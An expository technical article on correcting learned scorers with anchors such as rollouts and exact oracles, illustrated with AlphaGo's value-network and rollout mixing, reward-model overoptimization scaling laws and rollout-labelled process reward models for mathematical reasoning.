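# Grounding learned scorers with rollouts, endgame tablebases and proof checkers

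## Learned scores under search, and what it means to ground one

A learned scorer is a trained model that takes a candidate (a chess position, an answer to a question, one step of a proof) and returns a number estimating how good it is. Engineers use these quick estimates because finding out the true quality is slow or expensive. Nobody can play every chess position out to its end with perfect moves on both sides, and no company can pay people to grade each of the millions of answers that a language model writes during training.

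Game-playing programs have long paired a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used both, and its programmers designed the evaluation function largely by hand. Many later systems learn the evaluation function through training instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the Go program AlphaGo and its value network, a neural network that predicts the outcome of a game from a position. The value network learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a separate game the program had played against itself and paired with that game's result. Developers of language models use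 reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one a person will prefer.

A slightly wrong scorer does little harm until an optimiser uses its scores to pick candidates.

### How optimisers pick

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to the same question, the scorer rates each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer without changing the model.

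In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Each round starts from the previous round's updated model, so a long run can end in answers that the original model would almost never have written.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method inside AlphaGo, takes longer to explain. The program keeps a tree in memory in which each node is a position and each branch a move. It repeats a cycle of four phases, which Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe roughly as follows:

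1. Selection. The program walks down the tree from the current position. At each node it takes the move with the highest sum of two terms, the average result of that move so far and a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion. When the walk leaves the part of the tree already in memory, the program adds a new node there.
3. Evaluation. The new position needs a number. The classic method plays random moves until the game is over and reads off the result; AlphaGo blends a result of this kind with the value network's estimate.
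4. Backup. The number travels back up the path, and the program updates the average and the visit count of every move along it.

The usual sum in the selection phase is Q(s,a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Q(s,a) is the average result of move a in position s, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the position and to the move, and the constant C sets the bonus's weight. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average or, in AlphaGo's case, the most visits.

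Tree search is an optimiser in the same sense as best-of-n. A high score at a new node raises the average of every move that led there, so the next walks go that way more often. Those extra visits also partly correct the problem, because they search deeper and may find the reply that ruins the line. Świechowski and colleagues discuss "optimistic actions", moves that look promising but are easy to refute. Until the search reaches the refutation, the whole path to such a move keeps an inflated score, and the program plays it if time runs out first.

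### Why the winner is usually overrated

Exploitation means that the optimiser selects something because the scorer overrates it. Nothing has to intend this. Best-of-n sampling amounts to sorting a list and taking the top entry, and that is enough. (Writers on tree search also use the word in an unrelated sense, for spending simulations on the moves that have done best so far.)

A scorer that is right on average can still be unsafe, because it tends to overestimate the option it scores highest, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose that three options all have a true value of zero, and that each estimate has an error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty options the expected disappointment is about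 two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. More candidates give more chances for a large lucky error, and picking the maximum selects for such errors. The effect weakens when the true values lie further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's simulated numbers.

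The same thing happens in current language-model systems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it does better on a small set of test questions. These loops have no learned scorer, only a noisy measurement, but selection still favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance. In their model, the top-scoring of K rewrites looks better than it is by (1 − h²)σκ. Here σ is the spread of the measured scores within a batch, excluding any error common to the whole batch, h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen). An error that all candidates share doesn't affect the choice because it moves every score equally. Over whole runs, the final score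 was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on held-out questions when the loop selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

An inflated score does not necessarily lead to a bad choice, though. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that someone who only wants the best treatment cares about which one is best, not about its estimate. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate can then be sensible even though that estimate is too high. If scorers failed only in this way, grounding them would mostly be a matter of correcting the reported scores.

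*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quantifies that mild case. It assumes the score is the true value X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. If a candidate scores some distance above the average, its expected true value is above the average by only Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of that distance. When X and Z have equal variance, this fraction is one half. Under these assumptions, harder optimisation still raises the expected true value, but by less than it raises the score.

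Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the large model's scores for the same answers. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the curve had the form d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, after which further selection lowers the large model's score. Independent normal noise cannot produce a fall, so either the errors have some other distribution, as Gao and colleagues note, or there is another kind of failure.

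A likely cause is that a scorer's errors are systematic and concentrated in regions where it had little data to learn from. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, yet far too optimistic about the options an optimiser uses it to choose, because those options are distributed differently from the past data. The paper simulates matching refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment can beat a random one. The standard method, which evaluates new assignments with a predictive model, still reported employment gains of around 60 per cent. Training and evaluating on separate halves of the data does not reliably fix this, because models trained on each half can share a bias.

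More training data does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the true gain from optimising against a reward model grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the model and K is the optimisation budget, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M. Taken at face value, that turns a thousand comparisons into a trillion. (Their largest dataset had 300,000, so the trillion is an extrapolation and nobody's plan.)

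Another remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and rate it with another. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, trains a scorer for actions partly on the scorer's own highest estimate for the next situation, so overestimates can feed back into training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) credits the first analysis of this problem to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993, who found that with m actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the training target can be too high by as much as γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where γ is the discount on future reward. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the common deep-learning version of this two-estimate remedy as only a partial fix. The second set of estimates also comes from a learned scorer, and it helps to the extent that it errs in different places from the first.

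### Grounding a score: moves A and B

An anchor is a more reliable signal that corrects a learned scorer. Three kinds matter most. A rollout plays a line to its actual end and records the result. An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with up to a set number of pieces. A proof checker is a program that verifies each inference in a formal proof.

How much an anchor helps depends a good deal on how the system uses it. Suppose moves are rated on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. Move A has a learned score of +0.9 but a true value of −1, while move B has +0.2 for both. A system that uses only the learned scores picks A, which loses by force.

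Now suppose that an anchor supplies the true values and the program averages them with the scorer's values, giving weight λ to the anchor and 1 − λ to the scorer. A's score becomes 0.9 − 1.9λ, while B's stays at 0.2. B scores higher than A only when λ exceeds 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37. At λ = 0.3, the program still plays A, the losing move, even though the anchor has supplied A's true value.

The threshold also depends on the size of the scorer's error. In general, λ has to exceed g/(g + t), where g is A's lead in learned score and t is B's lead in true value. If A's true value were −0.1 instead of −1, A would still be the worse move, but B's true lead would shrink to 0.3 and the threshold would rise to 0.7. An even mix would then choose A. Whoever chooses λ in advance doesn't know how large the scorer's errors will be on the moves the search ends up comparing.

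Mixing is one of four ways to use an anchor. The second is to replace the learned score with the anchor's verdict wherever there is one. In the example, this means setting λ to 1, which selects B however badly the scorer has misjudged A.

A filter uses the anchor to remove bad candidates before the scorer ranks them, as when a tree search prunes moves that it can show to be lost. The learned score still decides among the remaining candidates, so a filter that removes only lost moves doesn't protect against a drawn move that the scorer rates as a win.

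The last use is to relabel the scorer's training data. Move A is added as a training example with the anchor's score of −1, and the next version of the scorer should rate A and moves like it lower. This spreads the correction to cases the anchor never scored and adds no computation when the program later plays. The new version is still a learned scorer, though, and the optimiser will select for its errors.

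### The argument from an exact oracle

Of the four uses, the override has the most potential, provided the anchor is good enough. The anchor would have to meet the standard of an exact oracle, a procedure that, if implemented correctly, is right by construction for every case in its domain. The hope behind much work on grounding can then be stated as an argument with four premises.

Premise 1: The oracle's verdict replaces the learned score, and does not merely adjust it.

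Premise 2: The oracle covers the cases that the optimiser actually produces.

Premise 3: The oracle answers the question that its users meant to ask.

Premise 4: The oracle is itself free of faults, in its code and in whatever that code relies on.

Conclusion: Exploitation ends.

Search can exploit a scorer only if some candidate scores higher than it deserves. If every candidate's score is the oracle's verdict, and every verdict is correct about what people care about, no such candidate exists, so searching harder cannot find one. A very accurate scorer does not give the same guarantee, because an optimiser that tries enough candidates is likely to find even a rare error.

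A rollout is an anchor but not an exact oracle. It ends in a real result, with no learned estimate involved, but that result comes from one continuation played by one policy and may differ from the result under best play. Suppose A loses only to a single quiet reply, which the rollout policy seldom finds. Rollouts from A might then average +0.5. If B's rollouts average +0.2, the mixed score for A is 0.9 − 0.4λ, which stays above 0.2 for every λ up to 1, so even an override (λ = 1) picks the losing move.

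## Rollouts mixed with a value network in AlphaGo

In a rollout, a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, chooses every move for both sides until the game ends. The rules of Go then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The average z over many rollouts from a position s approaches the value of s under the policy p:

v^p(s) = the expected z when both sides choose their moves with p

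Who wins under perfect play is a different question, and its answer comes from working backwards from finished games:

v*(s) = the actual result if the game is over at s, and otherwise the highest −v*(s′) among the positions s′ one move away

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who moves into it.

These two values can differ greatly. Suppose Black wins only by finding three exact moves in a row, and the policy finds each of them one time in four. The policy then plays all three in one rollout out of 64, so v^p is about −0.97 while v* is +1. Running a million rollouts would estimate v^p more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to +1. The search tree can close the gap by gradually replacing the policy's random choices with moves that the search has compared. Given unlimited time, Monte Carlo tree search converges to v*,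 but a program in a real game stops long before that.

Rollouts have the advantage of working from any legal position. Developers also apply the idea to language models, sampling completions of a half-written solution to label its steps.

The word "rollout" can also mean a simulation of the tree search, which in AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, stops at a neural network's estimate and does not play the game out. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of AlphaZero, uses the word this way when it reports that doubling the "rollouts" during play adds about 200 points of Elo, the standard rating scale for players.

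### One simulation from root to backup

AlphaGo's search has the usual phases of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup, but it evaluates each new position with both a value network and a rollout. For every branch (s,a), meaning move a in position s, the program stores a prior probability P(s,a) from a policy network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. It also stores the number (N_v) and sum (W_v) of the value network's estimates from simulations that passed through the branch, and the number (N_r) and sum (W_r) of the rollout results.

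A simulation begins at the root, the position now on the board. At each step the program takes the move with the highest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), as in the standard method, but the bonus u also depends on the prior probability:

u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N_r(s,b)) / (1 + N_r(s,a))

The sum runs over all moves b from s, and Silver and colleagues set the constant c to 5. The bonus is large for moves that the policy network rates as likely.

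The walk ends at a leaf, s_L. A GPU runs the value network on this position once and returns v(s_L). Meanwhile, a CPU plays one rollout from the same position with a fast, weak policy and returns z. The two combine into the leaf's evaluation:

V(s_L) = (1 − λ)v(s_L) + λz

AlphaGo used λ = 0.5. If the network's estimate is +0.6, V is −0.2 when the rollout ends in a loss and +0.8 when it ends in a win. One rollout therefore carries very little information, so the method depends on averaging many of them.

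That happens in the backup phase. The program adds v(s_L) and z to the accounts of every branch along the path, so that each branch's average becomes

Q(s,a) = (1 − λ)W_v/N_v + λW_r/N_r

If 100 simulations have passed through a move, the network's estimates average +0.6, and 55 of the 100 rollouts were wins (an average of +0.1), Q is the mean of the two averages, 0.35. Many threads search at once, so while a rollout is running, the program temporarily adds three losses to the moves along its path. These losses steer the other threads toward other moves until the real result replaces them.

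When a branch has gathered enough rollouts, about 40 in the published settings, the search adds the next position to the tree. Silver and colleagues chose the final move by visit count rather than highest average score because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers, such as a few lucky scores.

*Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (Shaheen, Badr and colleagues, 2025) reverses the weights in the formula, putting λ on the value network and 1 − λ on the rollout. This makes no difference at λ = 0.5, but the 2016 experiments also used λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the reversed formula swaps the value-network-only and rollout-only programs.

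### What the 2016 tests compared

Silver and colleagues first trained a value network on complete human games, but it memorised them. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on the test set. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position.

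The remedy was to train on 30 million self-play positions, each from a separate game. For each one, a policy network that imitates human players played up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and a stronger policy network, improved through reinforcement learning, finished the game for both sides. Only the position after the random move went into the data, labelled with the final result. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The earlier test error apparently came from human games and the new one from self-play, so it is safer to compare the gaps between training and test error. That gap fell from 0.18 to 0.008.

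Each label used to train AlphaGo's value network is the result of a rollout with a strong policy, so the network can be seen as a compressed record of rollouts that would take far too long to run during a game. The policy network needs 3 milliseconds per move, so a 200-move rollout would take 0.6 seconds. According to Silver and colleagues, one evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the stronger policy network and used 15,000 times less computation.

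The rollouts that AlphaGo ran during play were much cruder. Their policy was a linear model based mostly on small local patterns of stones, and it picked the human expert's move 24.2% of the time, against 57.0% for the best policy network. But it took only 2 microseconds per move, so one CPU thread could play about 1,000 games a second from an empty board. At every stage of human expert games, the value network predicted the result better than the average of 100 such rollouts.

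Silver and colleagues tested whether the rollouts add anything, which accuracy alone might lead one to doubt, in a tournament that gave every variant 5 seconds a move, 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The variants without the policy network got their prior probabilities from a simpler pattern-based policy. A gap of 230 Elo points corresponds to winning about 79% of games.

| How the program evaluated positions | λ | Elo with policy network | Elo without policy network |
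|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 0.5 | 2890 | 2077 |
| Rollouts only | 1 | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 0 | 2177 | 1655 |

With the policy network, the even mix won 99% of its games against the version using only the value network and 95% against the version using only rollouts. Mixing added more than 400 points over the better single method, with or without the policy network. Silver and colleagues concluded that the two evaluations complement each other, because the value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players and the rollouts exactly score games between weak ones.

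The hardware probably contributed to the mix's advantage. Rollouts run on CPUs and neural networks on GPUs, so dropping the rollouts leaves CPUs underused without making the network faster. The tournament included only three values of λ. An even mix (λ = 0.5) beat both extremes, but an untested value might have done better.

The tournament measured playing strength, so it can't separate exploitation of the scorer from other reasons a program loses. With the policy network, rollouts alone won 61% of their games against the value network alone, even though the value network judged positions more accurately. Exploitation could explain this, because the accuracy test used positions from human games, while a search keeps steering towards positions that the network overrates. But the value network should then do even worse without the policy network, because the search should wander into stranger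 positions, where a network trained on sensible games ought to suffer most. Instead, it won 78% of its games against rollouts alone (last column).

### When averaging two wrong estimates helps

A measurement's bias is the error that remains after averaging many repetitions, and its variance measures how much the repetitions scatter around their average. Suppose that in some position the value network's estimate is too high by b_v = 0.3. It gives the same answer each time, so it has no variance. Rollouts are too low by 0.1 on average (b_r = −0.1) because the weak policy misses a good continuation, and the average of the rollouts has a variance of s² = 0.01, which is what about 100 rollouts from an evenly balanced position would give.

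The mean squared error of the mix is then

MSE(λ) = ((1 − λ)b_v + λb_r)² + λ²s²

and the weight that minimises it is

λ = b_v(b_v − b_r) / ((b_v − b_r)² + s²)

or the nearer end of the range when the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1. The table works this out for the original network and for a better one whose bias is only 0.05.

| Network bias | Network alone | Even mix | Rollouts alone | Best mix |
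|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | 0.0053 at λ ≈ 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.02 | 0.0008 at λ ≈ 0.23 |

An even mix of the poor network and rollouts does better than either alone. With the better network and equally good rollouts, an even mix does slightly worse than the network alone. Giving rollouts a weight of λ ≈ 0.23 could still help, but any weight above about 0.46 makes the mix worse than the network alone.

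Much of the gain in this example comes from the two biases having opposite signs, so that they partly cancel. If the rollouts were also too high, by 0.1, the even mix would have an error of 0.0425, more than double that of rollouts alone. This case is the most concerning for a search, which selects for high scores and so will find the moves that both methods overrate.

Programmers have sometimes arranged the cancellation on purpose. In Go, White gets extra points, called komi, for moving second. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the program DeepZenGo. Its value network had learned from games with a komi of 7.5, but it had to play a tournament with a komi of 6.5. The difference rarely changes who wins, but it mattered in a game that the program lost to Mi Yuting, one of the world's top players. One of DeepZenGo's developers proposed scoring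 the rollouts with a komi of 5.5, so that the combined evaluation would behave as if the komi were 6.5. This works because the network's bias has a known size and direction, which is seldom true of a learned scorer's errors.

Rollouts can also introduce an error that the network doesn't have. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but it made several senseless moves in the game it lost. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf interprets some of them as threats that any competent opponent would answer. The search finds the opponent's correct reply, but its statistics also include lines in which the opponent plays elsewhere and the threat succeeds.

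Some invented numbers show how this could happen. AlphaGo is losing, and it compares a quiet move with an empty threat. The network correctly ranks the quiet move higher, at −0.90 against −0.95 for the threat. But the quiet move wins only 10% of its rollouts, an average of −0.8, while the threat wins 20%, an average of −0.6. The even mix rates the quiet move at −0.85 and the threat at −0.775, so the program plays the threat, as it would at any λ above 0.2. In this case the search exploits an error in the anchor, not in the learned scorer.

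Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, had no access to AlphaGo's internal numbers, so his account is only a plausible diagnosis. He suggested that in such positions the program should back up the value of the opponent's best reply instead of an average over replies. This amounts to replacing v^p with something closer to v* wherever the two are known to differ.

### How the weight moved to the network

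*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind set AlphaGo's search parameters, including the mixing ratio. At first the team tuned one parameter at a time and played 1,000 games for each value. With 400 GPUs, testing one value took 6.7 hours, so testing five values for each of six parameters would have taken 8.3 days.

Bayesian optimisation needs fewer games. The program plays a small batch of games with one combination of settings against a fixed version of itself, and a statistical model uses the results to estimate the win rates of untried combinations. The method then tests the combination with the largest expected improvement. Chen and colleagues used 50 games per combination, which gives each measured win rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but the model pools evidence across combinations.

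Before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round of development and to 64.4% in another. These gains come from tuning all the search parameters together, so we can't tell from them how much the mixing ratio contributed. Over successive versions of AlphaGo, the tuning gave increasing weight to the value network, and Chen and colleagues report that this eventually led the team to abandon rollouts.

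The best weight also depended on the stage of the game. Early versions used a constant ratio throughout, and the team replaced it with a formula in the move number m:

r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₁₅₀) + a(m − 150))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, r₁₅₀ is the ratio at move 150, and a controls how fast the ratio changes. An earlier form also had a term for the number of visits to a position, but its best coefficient was zero. With that term at zero, the strongest settings all had a ratio of about 0.48 near move 150, close to an even mix. AlphaGo's self-play games were usually decided between moves 150 and 200, so the ratio mattered most in that range.

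Chen and colleagues state that the tuned formula put more weight on the value network early in the game and less towards the end, but they do not define which of the two estimates r multiplies. If r multiplies the rollout estimate, as λ does, a must be positive. With an invented slope of a = 0.01, the rollouts' share would be 17% at the start, 48% at move 150 and 72% at move 250.

Rollouts are more reliable late in the game because fewer moves remain to be played. A rollout from the opening runs through a couple of hundred weak moves, so its result has little to do with the position it started from. Near the end, the fast policy has less room for mistakes. Chen and colleagues also found the value network better at judging the whole board in the opening. In the worked example, if the rollouts' bias falls to zero and their variance to 0.0025, the best λ for the better network, which has a bias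 of 0.05, rises from 0.23 to 0.5.

The tuning is limited as evidence about exploitation because it measured success by win rate against another AlphaGo. If both players misjudge the same kind of position, neither is likely to take advantage of the other's mistake, so rollouts that would have exposed the error add little to the win rate. The tuning could therefore have favoured the value network because the network had become more accurate, or partly because the test opponents had the same faults.

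### AlphaGo Zero moves the anchor into training

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) state in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program uses no rollouts and relies on its neural network to evaluate positions. Its λ is therefore in effect zero. Plaat classifies the change as a move from evaluation by sampling to evaluation by generalising from examples.

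AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That result is weak evidence about rollouts, because so much else had changed. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that a more modern network architecture alone added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks into one added roughly another 600.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but kept the rollouts. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Rollouts were not the only difference, since Master also used hand-designed input features and started its training on human games. These matches show that a program can reach superhuman strength without rollouts, but they don't show how adding a few back would have affected its play.

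The results of finished games still mattered, but they now entered through training. In each round AlphaGo Zero plays 25,000 games against itself and stores every position s with the game's eventual winner z and the search's move probabilities π. Training then adjusts the network's value estimate v and its own move probabilities p to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the game's result. The second pulls p towards π, and the third, where θ is the network's weights, discourages overfitting. This method relabels the scorer's training data, which is one of the four ways to use an anchor.

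The games that produced the labels also became much better. The 2016 value network learned from games in which a policy network chose moves without any search. The value network in the version that played Lee Sedol learned from fast games played by AlphaGo itself, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for every move of its training games. Each label is still the result of one game under one policy p, so the network still learns v^p, not v*. But p is now a strong player that looks ahead, so v^p should be much closer to v* than it is under a policy that matches the expert's move a quarter of the time.

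In a 2017 question-and-answer session on Reddit, David Silver, who led the project, credited the search with making this training stable. Thomas Anthony, who had independently developed a similar algorithm, gave a more detailed explanation there. Suppose a position looks good only because the policy plays it badly for the other side. A learner without search will first learn to steer towards this position and only later find out that it was overvalued. A tree search that heads for the same position spends simulations on it and can find the better defence before training rewards the policy for going there. Anthony presented this as his best explanation, not as something he had tested separately.

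Some of the labels depend on the scorer, though. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that it evaluated as clearly lost, so the label of a resigned game came from the program's own estimate. To check these estimates, it played 10% of its training games to the end without resigning, and used them to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games it could have won.

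With the rollouts removed, only the network evaluates unfinished positions during play. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, after two passes or 722 moves, the program scores the board by the rules and uses that exact score instead of the network's estimate. Most simulations stop long before then.

Everywhere else, the program depends on earlier training having corrected the network's errors. Silver argued in a podcast, covered by Chess.com in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, that the way to correct such "delusions" was "to have more iterations of reinforcement learning". Further iterations can correct mistakes that come up in self-play, but a position that neither side ever steers towards produces no results to learn from. Researchers have since built adversaries that beat strong Go programs by leading them into such positions.

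## Rollouts as a check on step scores in language-model reasoning

A half-written solution to a maths problem is a little like an unfinished game of Go, in that its quality is hard to judge directly. But a language model can continue it to a final answer, and if the right answer is already known, a program can compare the two. The known answer serves the same purpose as the rules that score a finished Go board.

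A model called the completer receives the problem and the first few steps of a solution, then writes the rest k separate times. The estimated value of the latest step is the share of these completions that end in the known answer. As in Go, this estimates v^p, the chance of success under one particular policy. The method needs problems with answers that a program can check, and most of the research below uses school and competition mathematics.

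If six of k = 8 completions from a step reach the right answer, the step's value is 0.75. The standard error of this value is √(θ(1 − θ)/k), where θ is the true success rate, or about 0.15 here. A true rate anywhere from 0.41 to 0.93 would fit the result. Comparing two steps is harder still. If a good step raises θ from 0.6 to 0.7, the estimate from eight completions after the step will be lower than the estimate from eight before it about a quarter of the time. Halving the standard error takes 32 completions per step, which raises the total for a ten-step solution from 80 to 320.

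One way to use fewer completions is to look only for the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method, OmegaPRM, that does this with a binary search. It tests a step in the middle, then continues in whichever half should contain the first mistake, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16. The search relies on completions failing once the solution has gone wrong, but they often still reach the correct answer.

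### Labelling training data with completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used completions to train a step scorer, usually called a process reward model, without human labels for the steps. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea taken from tree search.

Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote 15 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. A completer with 7 billion parameters then continued each solution eight times from every step, which gave about 440,000 labelled solutions. A step's soft label is the share of its completions that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because they were easier to use, but scorers trained on soft labels did about as well.

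After that, the scorer rates new solutions without the completer, so the rollouts relabel training data but check nothing while the scorer is in use.

The scorer worked well by the standards of 2023. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, it chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model for each problem, and 44.5% of its choices were right. The figure was 40.4% for a scorer trained only on whole solutions and 39.4% for taking the most common answer. As the reward in reinforcement learning, the scorer raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the whole-solution scorer raised it to 31.3%.

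Some results also suggested that the scorer was being exploited. The 70-billion-parameter scorer's picks became more accurate as it chose from more candidates, but when the generator and scorer each had 7 billion parameters, accuracy tended to fall, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Before reinforcement learning against the step scorer, picking by its score gave 37.3% on the MATH sample, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After that training, it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

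The labels were checked against manual labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the manual ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions.

### Wrong steps that succeed and correct steps that fail

This fall is unexpected, because more samples usually improve an estimate. Suppose a model recovers from an arithmetic slip in one step 30% of the time, but solves a much harder problem only 5% of the time after a correct first step. Soft labels rank the wrong step above the correct one, and extra completions only measure this ranking more precisely. With hard labels and k = 8, the wrong step passes as good 94% of the time and the correct step 34% of the time. At k = 32, the correct step passes 81% of the time, but the wrong one passes almost always.

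Recoveries at such rates do occur. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct conclusions that two reasoning models had written for competition problems. They deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10, and gave the model this text as the first step of its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still reached the right answer 28.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 37.0%. If every question had these rates, at least one of eight completions would succeed 93% and 98% of the time. (The true figures would be lower, because some questions are much harder to recover on than others.)

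The same experiment shows that rollouts from correct steps can fail. When Liao and colleagues left the reasoning correct and removed only the answer, the first model succeeded 94.8% of the time, but Qwen3-8B succeeded only 71.4% of the time. A soft label based on Qwen3-8B's rollouts would therefore average about 0.7 for a correct step.

A stronger completer reaches the right answer from more of the correct steps, but also from more of the wrong ones, because it can take back bad reasoning, whereas a Go player cannot take back a bad move. A perfect solver would therefore succeed from every step, and its completions could not be used to identify the wrong ones.

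Larger completers have brought little improvement. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from the public dataset PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, slightly below two models with 1.5 billion, although the smaller two specialised in mathematics. These figures are far below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, probably in part because that figure comes from grade-school problems, which leave less room for either kind of error.

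Xie and colleagues then had another language model read every successful completion. If a later step explicitly corrected the step under test, the completion counted as a failure. With one completer, this raised agreement from 61% to 71%. But the judge is also a learned model, so the rollout labels now depend on the kind of judgement they were supposed to check. The judge also does not help when completions from a correct step fail, because a later mistake is no evidence about an earlier step. For these cases, Xie and colleagues let the trained scorer overwrite labels that it strongly disagreed with.

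### Completions, a judge model and people as sources of labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes scorers that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on labels from three sources. The team labelled the same 860,000 solutions once using completions and once using a judge model with 72 billion parameters, and took human labels from PRM800K.

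The team tested each scorer in two ways. The first was *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark on which a scorer has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. The second was best-of-8 sampling, with accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
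|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote beat all three scorers with 66.2%, but Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal well. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, which a scorer trained on completions has learned to predict. A scorer loses points on this test when it marks down a solution that reaches the right answer despite a mistake in the middle.

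Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. Among the model-written solutions with correct answers in *ProcessBench*, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. When Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on such solutions, one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located 3.8% of the errors, while one trained on human labels located 38.2%. Wang and colleagues had reported that their labels beat PRM800K on MATH, but they compared them using best-of-n, which can't detect this weakness.

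On OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems, the scorer trained on the Qwen team's completions accepted only 41.3% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the scorer trained on human labels. The scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 93.8% of them but located only 7.4% of the errors in flawed solutions. Labels from completions can evidently make a scorer too strict or too lenient, depending on the completer and the data.

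The comparison with human labels is partly confounded because PRM800K contains different solutions. In the comparison with the judge model, which does not have this problem, completions were worse at finding errors even though they are tied to a known answer.

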